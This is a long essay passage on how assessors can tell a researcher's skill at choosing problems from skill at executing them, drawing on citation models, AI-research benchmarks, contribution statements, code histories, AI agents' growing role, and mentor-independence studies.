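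To estimate Q for someone with many papers, one averages the logarithms of their citation counts, subtracts the average of log *p*, which was 0.92 for these physicists, and exponentiates the result. A physicist whose papers have a geometric mean of 20 citations gets a Q of about 8. Because of the logarithms, a single hit has little effect. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49, and those with a high Q repeatedly published well-cited papers. Q is also fairly stable. For 95% of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the values from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than luck would explain.

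That makes Q a reasonable measure of something lasting, but it doesn't separate choosing from executing. In the model, scientists pick their projects at random, so skill at picking them has no place in it. Suppose one physicist reliably finds projects with twice the usual potential. Her papers get twice the citations and her estimated Q doubles, as it would if she executed twice as well. Sinatra and colleagues found no correlation between Q and *p*, but this doesn't show that choosing problems is a matter of luck, because any advantage that lasts through a career ends up in Q. In *New study*, Northeastern University's news report on the research, team member Albert-László Barabási described Q as how good a scientist is at picking an idea and turning it into a discovery, which combines the two skills as Ana's 8 does.

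Q may also reflect more than ability. Sinatra and colleagues say that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected someone's institution, education or gender. Sinatra told Northeastern University that Q measures how the scientific community perceives a scientist's output, not the scientist's quality. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an extended version of an older model, in which authors copy citations at random from other papers' reference lists, could also produce scientists with a high Q. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant Q describes differences between people well enough but misses how one person's impact changes during a career.

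Luck also has a large effect on the impact of any one paper. The variances that Sinatra and colleagues report imply that differences in Q account for about a fifth of the variation in log impact among the physicists' papers, and luck, *p*, for the rest. Janosov and colleagues studied 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields and found a smaller share for luck, just over half in every field. The physicists had all spent at least 20 years in research, which may have made them more alike and so raised luck's share. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that the error in Q falls below 10% after about 20 papers. A fellow applying for a first job has perhaps two papers, and the ten-year citation counts for those won't be known for most of a decade.

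### Scoring the idea and the execution separately

A less demanding approach is to read finished papers and score each one separately for its idea and its execution. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, did this for 912 economics papers written from start to finish by AI systems and 41 papers by humans from two leading journals. To assess the idea, a language model summarized each abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, which Li's group had trained on thousands of publication decisions, then estimated how likely the idea was to be exceptional. To assess execution, another model read the whole paper and scored it out of 5.

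The human papers scored higher on both ideas and execution. The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution, and from these Li attributes about 71% of the overall difference to ideas and 29% to execution. These percentages match each gap's share of their sum.

The scores separate the idea from its execution less cleanly than they seem to. People usually write an introduction after they have the results, so a good executor who discovers what the data can show will describe a sharper question. The description of the idea also includes the strategy for establishing cause and effect, which makes up a quarter of the execution mark, so the same judgement can count towards both scores. In addition, the human papers had already been accepted by top journals, and the models that scored ideas had learned from where papers were published. A hiring committee that marks a candidate's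 papers for "originality" and "rigour" also faces the first of these difficulties, because it bases both marks on the finished papers and cannot see what the question looked like before someone worked on it.

### Fixing the problem and the coder

Experiments can do better, since the experimenter decides who does what. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, released October 2026) splits AI research between two roles. A Researcher designs experiments and interprets the results but never writes code. A Coder implements each experiment and reports what happened, without offering opinions or filling in important gaps. Because the Coder is always the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, better programming can't explain why one Researcher gets better results than another. The Coder also isn't told whether a human or a model is giving the instructions.

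The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. For each task, the Researcher has 40 hours on one graphics processor to get the best score it can. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts with relevant experience, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard, which is higher than what a typical expert in the group achieved.

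The compute multiplier compares how much compute two Researchers need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 processor hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When two runs finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower score. It counts the weaker run's whole budget, but only the hours the stronger run took to first reach that score. Averaged over tasks, the best of the 20 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That interval is wide even though models generally got six attempts at each task, mainly because results varied enormously from task to task. A ranking of two people based on a couple of test problems is likely to be even less certain.

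Splitting the work could hurt the results, because someone who can't see the code may miss an odd detail that would have suggested the next experiment. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The difference is well within chance, so the split probably did little harm, though the interval is wide enough to allow for a moderate effect in either direction.

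They did not repeat this check with humans, who may find the split more awkward. A monitor rejected about 5.6 experiments per run from the best human attempts, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals left out too much detail. Rejections used no processor time, and they became much rarer as the humans got used to the system. Still, describing an experiment fully to someone else is a separate skill, and a researcher who normally works alone may never have needed it.

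Some of the human experts' habits are worth looking for in a candidate. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score changed between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the top models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Most real projects have no agreed score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version in which the Researcher knew that somebody would score the work but not how. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Performance roughly halved for both models, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts never attempted this version, and they might have lost just as much. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 4.5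 mostly made them from its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

Deciding what to count as progress is closer to choosing a problem, but even here someone else had supplied the task. TasteVal gives everyone the same problem. It measures only judgement within a project, and Jaffe and Sherburn say plainly that they do not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. A brilliant result would therefore be much more useful to a lead with an existing agenda than to a board looking for someone to set one.

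### Letting the proposer choose the question

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to testing problem selection. Six AI models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working once alone and once as a team. For each paper, they proposed five small follow-up experiments, with no suggested direction. They also forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. One of two other agents then carried out each proposal. The same two agents served all six models, so the ideas of a model that was weak at programming had a fair chance.

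Every experiment went ahead, including the ones their proposer had ranked last. An ordinary research record lacks results for low-ranked projects, because people drop them. Three AI auditors judged the results, and two models checked for earlier work. Together they found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of.

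The results separate the two abilities. The same agents ran the experiments designed by GPT-6 Luna, a small model, and by the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two models' experiments were sound equally often. But reviewers found the evidence from Luna's sound experiments informative about the hypothesis only 38% of the time, compared with 74% for Sol's. The difference therefore came from what the models chose to test and how they designed the tests.

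The rankings were less impressive. The proposing model's first choice was also the auditors' most valued experiment in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But always picking the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well, so the 38% may not reflect skill at selection. Coming up with good questions and knowing which is best may be separate skills, and a list of finished papers gives little evidence of the second.

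Kanke had no human participants to compare with, and AI models made all the judgements of value after seeing the results. The original papers also narrowed the choice a great deal. Most of the experiments extended the paper or checked its claims, and only about 5% opened a new direction. Finding a good next step from a recent paper is what Schulman calls idea-driven research. Choosing an agenda is harder, and an experiment limited to 45 minutes can't settle whether somebody chose a good one.

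### Giving ideas to randomly chosen experts

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran the largest of these experiments with human executors, to test whether ideas from an AI system lead to better research than ideas from human experts. In an earlier study, reviewers had preferred the AI system's ideas when they judged them as written proposals. In this one, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. All the ideas were about better ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy.

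The researchers named the topics they wanted to work on, and Si and colleagues then gave each of them a random idea from within those topics. This let people work on something they understood, but stopped the best executors from choosing the best ideas, a problem that spoils most comparisons between real projects. None of the researchers knew whether their idea came from a human or from the AI system. They could change details such as the dataset, and made about three changes each, but could not change the proposed method.

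They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
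| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, the AI system's ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly further, by almost 2 points overall compared with 0.6 for the human ideas. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, but when each idea is counted once, as it should be, the difference is small enough to be chance. The study therefore shows that the AI system's ideas had looked better than they were, but not that the human ideas were better.

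Poor execution is unlikely to explain the fall. Reviewers gave the two groups the same average rating for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea. Part of the explanation may be that reviewers of a bare idea tend to assume it will work. One said an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of finished papers checked whether the experiments had shown improvements, and noticed missing comparisons and high costs that hardly any reviewers had raised at the idea stage. The executors also replaced human evaluation of the outputs with automatic checks in six of the AI system's ideas, to save time and money. An idea that depends on an unaffordable experiment is poorly chosen, but leaving these six out did not change the result.

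In the additive model, random assignment spreads good and bad executors over both groups, so execution roughly cancels out when we compare the averages. It doesn't cancel out for a single idea, because each idea had only one executor, and luck also affected its score. A score of 5.3 could be due to the idea or to the person who carried it out. The study can be used to compare two sources of ideas, but not to rank the 19 humans who each contributed an idea. To do that, Si and colleagues would have needed several ideas from each person, with a different executor for each idea.

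Within each group, an idea's rating before execution had little correlation with its rating afterwards. An appendix gives the correlation between overall scores as 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI system's. With only 19 human ideas, 0.16 is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.6, so expert opinion of a proposal may still be moderately useful. Noise in the later ratings, from executors and luck, would also hide some of any real connection. These were also small projects on prompting, which may be harder to tell apart in advance than questions of very different importance. Even so, reviewers' enthusiasm for a proposal is weaker evidence of good problem selection than a funder might assume. Earlier questions from the same applicant that several other people went on to answer would be better evidence, because no single executor could have been responsible for all the results.

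## Finding out who chose the problem and who did the work

An assessor can't hand a candidate's old ideas to several randomly chosen researchers, so they have to rely on the records a finished project leaves of who did what. Some take seconds to check, such as the order of the authors' names, while the history of the code can take an afternoon. Most are better evidence about execution than about problem selection.

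### Author order

In most of computer science, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last author supervised it. Economists usually list names alphabetically, as do many theoretical computer scientists, so an assessor has to know the field's convention to interpret the order of names.

The fellow who studied deception probes would be the first author of his paper, and his mentor the last. An assessor could correctly infer that the fellow ran the experiments. But he would also have been first author if he had thought of the question himself, so the assessor could learn almost nothing from the order about who chose it. Even as evidence of who did the work, author order is only a rough guide. Li, Zhang and Larivière (2023), in *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems*, review earlier work and report that guesses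 about a first author's contribution are wrong more often in larger teams.

Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used LaTeX macros to estimate how co-authors divided the work. LaTeX is the typesetting system that most mathematical fields use. It lets authors define macros, short commands that stand for longer ones, and people carry their favourites from paper to paper. The study collected 1.6 million LaTeX files from 1991 to 2023. When a macro in a joint paper matched one from an author's other work, the researchers credited that author, and when it matched several authors they shared the credit. This method gave an estimate for 730,914 papers. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, for instance, they traced 8 macros to Huber and 40 to Lindner, and so put Huber's share of the writing at one sixth.

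Yang and colleagues measured how each author's own macros were spread over a paper. First authors concentrated on technical sections, such as methods and results, and last authors on conceptual ones, such as the introduction and discussion. These are shares of each author's own contribution, so they don't show who wrote most of a section. Suppose a first author has 40 macros in a paper, 4 of them in the introduction, and the last author has 8, with 2 in the introduction. The last author has put a quarter of their effort into the introduction and the first author only a tenth, but the first author still wrote twice as much of it. First authors also contributed the most overall.

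To check the method, Yang and colleagues compared its results with nearly 1,300 contribution statements from four journals. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% were also listed as writers in the statements, and it found 69% of all the writers listed there. The estimates fell with author position in computer science and stayed fairly flat in economics, as expected from the two conventions. For two papers, the team also counted every edit each author had made in Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor. The edit counts had a correlation of 0.50 with the macro estimates, but this could be chance because there were only 14 authors to compare.

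The method is therefore good enough for averages over many papers but too crude for judging one person. It works worst for the people alignment assessors most often have to judge. An earlier version of the study, *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025), warns that the method may underrate juniors publishing their first papers and overrate seniors with long histories. A fellow with no earlier papers has hardly any macros to match.

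The person who wrote the introduction may not have chosen the question. A supervisor may rewrite it in the last week because the fellow explained his own idea badly. Given the study, an assessor who knows nothing else about a paper can think it somewhat more likely that a senior last author shaped the thinking behind it, but the study can't establish that they did so in a given case. Nobody can tell from the study's own author lists which of the three authors thought of using macros. Pei came first on the earlier version and Yang on the later one, with a note that the two contributed equally.

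### Contribution statements

A contribution statement sets out which author did what, so it is an obvious place to look, but alignment papers often don't have one. Many journals now require them, and most of the evidence on how scientists use these statements comes from those journals, mainly in biology and medicine.

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) gathered the contribution statements of 89,575 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, and sorted the tasks into conceiving the research, performing experiments, analysing data and writing. They looked at scientists who had worked both in teams based in one city and in teams spread over several. The table gives the probability that such a scientist took part in each task.

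| | Team in one city | Team across cities |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing the data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

The same people conceived research less often when their colleagues were elsewhere. Someone who isn't credited with ideas may therefore lack that credit more because of the team than because of their ability, particularly if they were junior. In the scattered teams, two authors with similar citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time, but only 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In teams based in one city, this gap made almost no difference. A fellow who worked remotely for a famous mentor may have had less chance to contribute ideas than one who worked in the same office.

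Credit for conceiving research is also too common to distinguish people well. If the 63% applied to everyone in a five-person team in one city, about three of the five would have that credit.

The wording of the statements weakens the credit further. Until 2016, the PLOS journals used a list of five main tasks, including "Conceived and designed the experiments". That phrase covers both the mentor who asked whether probes survive fine-tuning and the fellow who thought of training a fresh one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations*, studied 138,787 PLOS papers and had to treat it as a single task. In one of their examples, three of seven authors conceived and designed the experiments, and one of the three, ES, also shared in each of the other four tasks. The statement doesn't give the size of anyone's share,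 so a reader can't tell who did most of a task. Lu and colleagues found that most authors, like ES, share every one of their tasks with someone else.

PLOS then switched to CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that many publishers now use. One role, "conceptualization", covers ideas and the formulation or evolution of a project's overarching goals. That is broader than problem selection, which an assessor might well take it to mean. The fellow qualifies because in week seven he proposed detecting drift without new labels, and his mentor qualifies because she posed the original question. A colleague who suggested over lunch that they compare two kinds of fine-tuning might qualify too. All three would appear under the same heading, although only one of them decided that the project was worth ten weeks. A person can also choose the problem without having the idea, by picking it from twenty that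 others proposed, and it isn't obvious that CRediT has a role for that.

Authors also report these roles themselves. Pei and colleagues note that the corresponding or senior author often decides what the statement says, and that person may be generous to a fellow who needs a job, or may sincerely remember the idea as their own. Research reviewed by Li and colleagues found that women were more likely to be credited with performing experiments, and men with conceiving them and writing. Whether that reflects who did the work or who got the credit, an assessor who relies on credit for conception will carry the pattern into hiring.

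Contribution statements are more useful for finding out who did the work. If only one person is listed for both the software and the analysis, that person very probably did both, or at least supervised the agent that did. Free-form statements like the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* can be even more useful, because they can also record who first proposed something.

### Acknowledgements, and an idea that somebody gave away

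Acknowledgements are quick to read and occasionally settle who chose the problem. "We thank J. for suggesting this question" is strong evidence that the authors did not think of it, since they would gain nothing by inventing the sentence. Thanks for "helpful discussions" could refer to anything from the central idea to a minor correction. If the authors thank nobody for the question, it still may not have been the first author's, because mentors are usually authors too and authors don't thank each other. According to Yang and colleagues, last authors also devote more of their writing to this section than first authors do, so the supervisor may be deciding whom to thank.

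Even generous acknowledgement may not help the originator much. The AI researcher David Krueger initiated the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published it in 2023, and the heads of leading AI companies and more than 100 AI professors signed it. CAIS named Krueger on its website and in the press release, and his role came up in media appearances, but he found that hardly anyone had noticed.

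Krueger says he told a couple of dozen people he knew that he would probably circulate such a statement. CAIS then decided on its own to go ahead. It kept him informed, but he no longer had the final say. An assessor who looked only at the statement's publisher and signatories would have seen Krueger as one name among hundreds, if at all.

CAIS also has a good claim to credit. Krueger grants that it shaped the vision and did the vast majority of the execution. He wrote in his original message that the details could matter a lot for how many people signed, and that he was probably not the right person to work out the strategy. He also wanted the letter to come from independent academics so that nobody could dismiss it as corporate publicity, but CAIS included the chief executives. Many reporters then focused on the companies, as Krueger had feared, but he now tends to think CAIS was right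 because the statement got more attention and put the executives on record.

So the decision that gave the statement much of its force came after the idea, and other people made it. That decision isn't quite execution, because by the rule from the probe example, a letter from academics and a letter that includes the chief executives might count as different projects. If they do, CAIS did some of the problem selection. An assessor could fairly credit Krueger with seeing early that a short public statement was worth having. His record here is no evidence that he could have organised one, and he never claimed that he could.

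This is also one person's account, and he openly admits that he wants more credit for what happened. People who believe that ideas are easy to come by would add that several others had probably thought of a public statement. Krueger replies that researchers who talk this way still guard their own ideas, which shows that they value ideas but not that this one was rare. However, his story is unusually easy to check because a couple of dozen people received the message.

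Krueger has also been on the other side of this arrangement. As a graduate student, he ran small experiments to show that an idea was promising, then recruited people who were glad to run one more in return for authorship. One such paper, "A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks", had the longest author list at a major machine-learning conference in 2017. Someone in the middle of a list like that may have contributed only one experiment, which somebody else designed.

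### Earlier proposals and lists of suggested projects

The most useful evidence about problem selection is a dated text, like Krueger's message, that states the question before anyone knew the answer. It can be a grant application, a fellowship application, a forum post or an email. An assessor can compare it with the finished paper to see whether the question stayed the same. The best examples also explain why the author preferred this question to others. These texts contain little about execution, though a proposal with a schedule shows whether the author could estimate how long the work would take.

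A dated proposal shows only that the candidate wrote the question down before the paper appeared. Someone else may have suggested it, and a two-page plan that a fellow writes in his first week may set out his mentor's question. A proposal written before they met would be much stronger evidence that the question was his. The number of ideas the candidate has published also matters. Anyone who posts fifty research questions a year will sometimes anticipate an important paper, and an assessor who sees only that post will be too impressed. Many good ideas start in conversation and leave no written record, so the absence of a proposal should count for very little.

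The question may have come from a mentor's fellowship page or a funder's list of research areas, so those are the next places to look. If the mentor's page offered a project on how much accuracy deception probes lose in fine-tuning, the fellow picked a project that was already defined. If the page listed only "robustness of probes", whoever narrowed that to ordinary fine-tuning did a substantial part of the choosing, because other ways of narrowing it would have led to different papers.

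Almost any paper will resemble some item on a long list of research questions, whether or not its author saw the list. Mentors may also add a project to their page after a fellow proposes it, so the date of the list matters as much as the date of the proposal. A candidate who wrote the list deserves credit for it, especially if other people took up the questions and made progress.

### The history of the code

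Many projects keep their code in a repository that records every saved change, with a date and a name. This record used to be the best evidence of execution. It could show who built the pipeline, who found a bug in the labels, and how long the bug had been there. The repository may also contain abandoned experiments that never reached the paper.

A repository's history shows much less about who chose the problem than about who did the work, except when a project changes direction halfway. In the fellow's repository, such a change would appear as a new folder for detecting drift in week seven, and the work on three more models would stop or never begin. An assessor could then see when the question changed and ask who had wanted to change it.

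Researchers often tidy a repository before releasing it and publish it as a single change under one name. Two people working at one screen will save their work under one account. The larger problem now is that the name on a change may belong to someone who asked an AI to write it and approved the result.

### When agents did part of the work

The most detailed figures on this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come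 from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

How often AI agents succeed depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A candidate who built a difficult inference system in the autumn of 2026 therefore probably contributed a good deal, while one who kept forty training runs healthy may have contributed much less. These judgements will go out of date quickly, since one of the success rates doubled in seven months. A complicated system from 2021, however, is still good evidence that its author could build one by hand.

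The amount of work in a record is now a poor guide too, because it depends on money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Over a ten-week project with fifty working days, that comes to $120,000, nearly three times the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. An independent researcher with one sound paper and a small budget may have done better than a company researcher with four papers.

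When agents make execution easy, a striking paper also becomes weaker evidence that the researcher chose the question well. Suppose one question in ten leads to a striking finding, and a fellow picks questions blindly. If he can pursue only one, he has a 10% chance of a striking paper. If agents let him try twenty and he writes up the best, his chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The paper will read as if he had seen from the start that the question was promising. A dated proposal guards against this, unless he wrote one for each of the twenty questions.

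The agent may even have supplied the question. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that suggests the question has the role the mentor had in the probe project, and a researcher who accepts its suggestion is choosing from pitched ideas. Unlike an agent, though, a mentor is usually named on the paper.

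### Asking authors to explain their work

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to respond to papers whose authors may not understand them. The public list for STOC 2027, one of the field's leading conferences, shows 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's organisers write that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The organisers expect that such authors could not say why they study the problem or what the natural next directions are.

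Solving a famous open problem was never strong evidence that a researcher chooses problems well, because the field had already chosen the problem. It used to be very strong evidence of skilled execution. But if an AI system found the proof and the author can't follow it, the paper isn't evidence that the author is good at either.

STOC now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one listed author to appear on screen and present the work themselves, though AI may help with the slides. The talk should cover the problem, why it matters, the key ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Reviewers don't have to watch the video and judge mainly the paper, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

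A good talk is evidence that the speaker understands the work, but weaker evidence of who did it. Somebody can study a proof for a fortnight after an agent has found it, and can learn good reasons for caring about a problem they picked at random. Only one author has to appear, so an assessor learns nothing about the fellow from a video by the mentor. The assessor also can't ask a recorded speaker questions. A poor talk is more informative than a good one, because the person who found the key idea in a proof can normally explain it, although nerves or speaking in a second language can spoil anyone's performance. The organisers call the new rules experiments, and it is too early to know whether assessors can use the videos to tell which authors understand their papers.

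STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and any substantive use of AI to be disclosed in the paper. The first requirement keeps responsibility with people, but it also means that an AI agent that proposed the question won't appear in the author list, so only the disclosure can reveal its part. The organisers suggest that every paper include a paragraph on "AI methodology", even if no AI was used. For an assessor, this paragraph has the same weakness as a contribution statement, because the authors write it and those who relied on AI most may be the least willing to say so. A disclosure such as "We used AI tools for coding and ideation" would also leave out whether AI proposed the question.

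### Is problem selection any safer?

If agents took over execution but people still chose the problems, a good question would still be a sign of a good researcher. Some evidence suggests that work is being divided this way. OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' research judgement. The "automated research intern" that the company set out to build by September 2026 carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, so a person still has to define the task. But OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, and one of the researchers it interviewed had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

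*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose research. The agents, running on six language models, received the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues then checked how many of the ideas in papers from the first eight months of 2026 also appeared in the proposals. Since researchers seldom have identical ideas, they compared the result with how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached 18% of that level.

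The agents' proposals agreed with the human papers far more often about the problem and the reason for studying it than about the approach or the research plan. For example, an agent might well have proposed checking whether deception probes survive fine-tuning, but it would have been less likely to suggest a workable way to do it. If that is right, just naming a worthwhile problem is one of the parts of research that are less safe from automation. By Hamming's standard, though, a problem is worth choosing only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, and the agents were weak at finding one.

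Matching what other people published is an odd measure of taste, because a brilliant but unfashionable proposal would score badly. To address this, Zhong and colleagues had experts judge proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper were rated worst, so most of them were probably not good ideas that the measure missed. The results may still understate what agents can do, because at least four of the six models were light ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a researcher at a large company would use something stronger. Some of the 2026 papers were presumably also written with help from AI, which makes the comparison with people less clear.

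Even if people remain better than AI agents at choosing problems for several years, assessors will find it harder to tell who is good at it. An agent can write a respectable one-paragraph research question in a minute, and nothing in the text shows who came up with it. Work on a large system at least leaves a history of false starts and repairs. Fluent proposals have therefore lost more of their value as evidence than difficult code has, although choosing problems is probably harder to automate.

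Proposals written before agents could write good ones are still as useful as they were for showing who chose the problem. So are questions that a person defended for months while colleagues doubted them, because an agent's suggestion is easy to drop. Conversations between a fellow and a mentor usually go unrecorded, but a conversation with an agent leaves a transcript. It can show who proposed the question, which alternatives the researcher turned down, and who noticed that the new probe might only be measuring the length of the answers. A candidate could select or edit transcripts before sharing them, and many will contain an employer's secrets. Still, a complete transcript would reveal more about who chose the problem than an author list does.

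## Reading the sequence of projects

One paper reflects one choice of question, and the author's mentor may have made it. Over several projects, a researcher changes mentors, employers and colleagues, while the field's fashions change too. If the questions stay good through these changes, the researcher probably had something to do with choosing them. In the additive model, each move pairs the same executor with a different chooser. A series of projects also includes decisions that a single paper can't, such as what to do next and what to give up.

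Any of these decisions may have an explanation unrelated to how well the person chooses problems. An assessor has to rule out such explanations before giving or withholding credit.

### The first project after a mentor

Suppose the fellow who studied deception probes leaves his mentor and spends a year on a grant. He could repeat the fine-tuning experiment on three more models, which was the original plan for the second half of his fellowship. He could continue working on detecting drift without new labels, which was his own idea. Or he could leave probes for a question his mentor has never worked on. Any of these could lead to a good paper, but an assessor would learn nothing new from the repeat about how he chooses problems.

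People often keep publishing with a mentor for mundane reasons, such as having results left over from earlier work. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) describe how Rosenfeld, after starting a tenure-track job, published a few papers with his doctoral adviser, mostly leftover results from his PhD or direct extensions of them. His department chair reprimanded him and said this could harm his career. An assessor can allow for such papers by ordering projects by when the work began, which may be years before publication.

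A researcher at a company may also stay on one topic because the job requires it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that some industry teams allow research only on a very specific agenda. He thinks a PhD is often a better place to learn to set a new agenda, because students can do whatever they want. Likewise, a change of subject after a fellowship may only mean that a manager now chooses the topic instead of the mentor.

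### Sorting papers before counting them

Rosenfeld had found no research to support his chair's warning, so he and Maksimov looked for evidence. They studied 3,401 computer scientists who had published for at least five years after their PhDs, and calculated what share of each year's papers they wrote with their former advisers. A clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups by how that share changed over time. The "highly independent" stopped writing with their advisers almost immediately, the "moderately independent" stopped gradually over about five years, and the "weakly independent" kept writing with them.

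| | Highly independent | Moderately independent | Weakly independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Papers during the PhD | 4.08 | 3.45 | 3.95 |
| Share of those written with the adviser | 49% | 61% | 69% |
| Average citations five years after the PhD | 2,311 | 1,924 | 1,622 |

The highly and weakly independent groups published about the same number of papers as students (4.08 and 3.95), and the difference could easily be chance. Someone who only counted papers at graduation could not have predicted how differently the two groups would work afterwards. The share of papers written with the adviser was a better clue. It implies that the highly independent group had written about 2.1 papers without their advisers, and the weakly independent group about 1.2. So it makes sense to sort a young researcher's papers by coauthor before counting them.

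However, a gap of less than one paper is too small to classify an individual. If each paper were an independent draw at the group's average rate, a student who had written four papers, all with the adviser, would still have a 33% chance of being in the highly independent group and only a 20% chance of being in the weakly independent one, mainly because few people are weakly independent.

Co-authorship is also an imperfect sign of who chose the question. A student may choose the question for a paper written with the adviser, or take one from another senior colleague for a paper written without the adviser. Rosenfeld and Maksimov themselves mention Zhu Han, who has published almost 50 papers with his doctoral adviser and is among the most cited 1% of researchers in any field.

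Rosenfeld and Maksimov go further than their data can support when they conclude that young computer scientists should generally stop collaborating with their advisers, the sooner the better. Students with good ideas of their own may leave their advisers early and would have done well anyway, while students who struggle may stay because they have no better offer. They reply that the highly and moderately independent groups had equally successful advisers, which suggests that the students were equally promising, but two students of the same adviser can differ greatly. The study also leaves out everyone who stopped publishing within five years, including any who left their advisers early and failed.

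### Distance from the mentor's subjects

Topic divergence, or how far a researcher's topics are from their mentor's, is a closer measure of problem selection than co-authorship is. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured it for more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, using papers from 1960 to 2021.

For each mentor and mentee, the researchers built a network of everything the two had published and linked two papers whenever some later paper cited both. An algorithm found clusters of closely linked papers, and each cluster of at least ten papers counted as a topic. A topic was new if the mentee had published on it and the mentor hadn't. A mentor's topic was primary if it took up more of the mentor's work than their median topic did, and secondary if it took up less.

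To measure distance, Xing and colleagues counted the links on the shortest path from each of the mentee's papers to each of the mentor's, and averaged the results:

L = average of d(e, r) over every mentee paper e and every mentor paper r

Here d(e, r) is the number of links between two papers. In all three fields, mentees' career citations rose with L, their distance from their mentors, up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. Since L and the outcome both depend on citations, the pattern might have been an artefact, so Xing and colleagues measured distance again with a language model that compared titles and abstracts, and found the same inverted U.

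Most mentees in the top fifth by citations had worked both on their mentors' topics and on new ones. Mentees who had dropped their mentors' topics entirely were slightly rarer in this group than among mentees in general. Those in the group who eventually overtook their mentors tended to start in a secondary topic and later move into subjects of their own. Only about 3% of mentees in chemistry and neuroscience, and 6% in physics, earned more citations than their mentors on their mentors' primary topics. It is therefore normal for a fellow's papers on deception probes to attract less attention than his mentor's.

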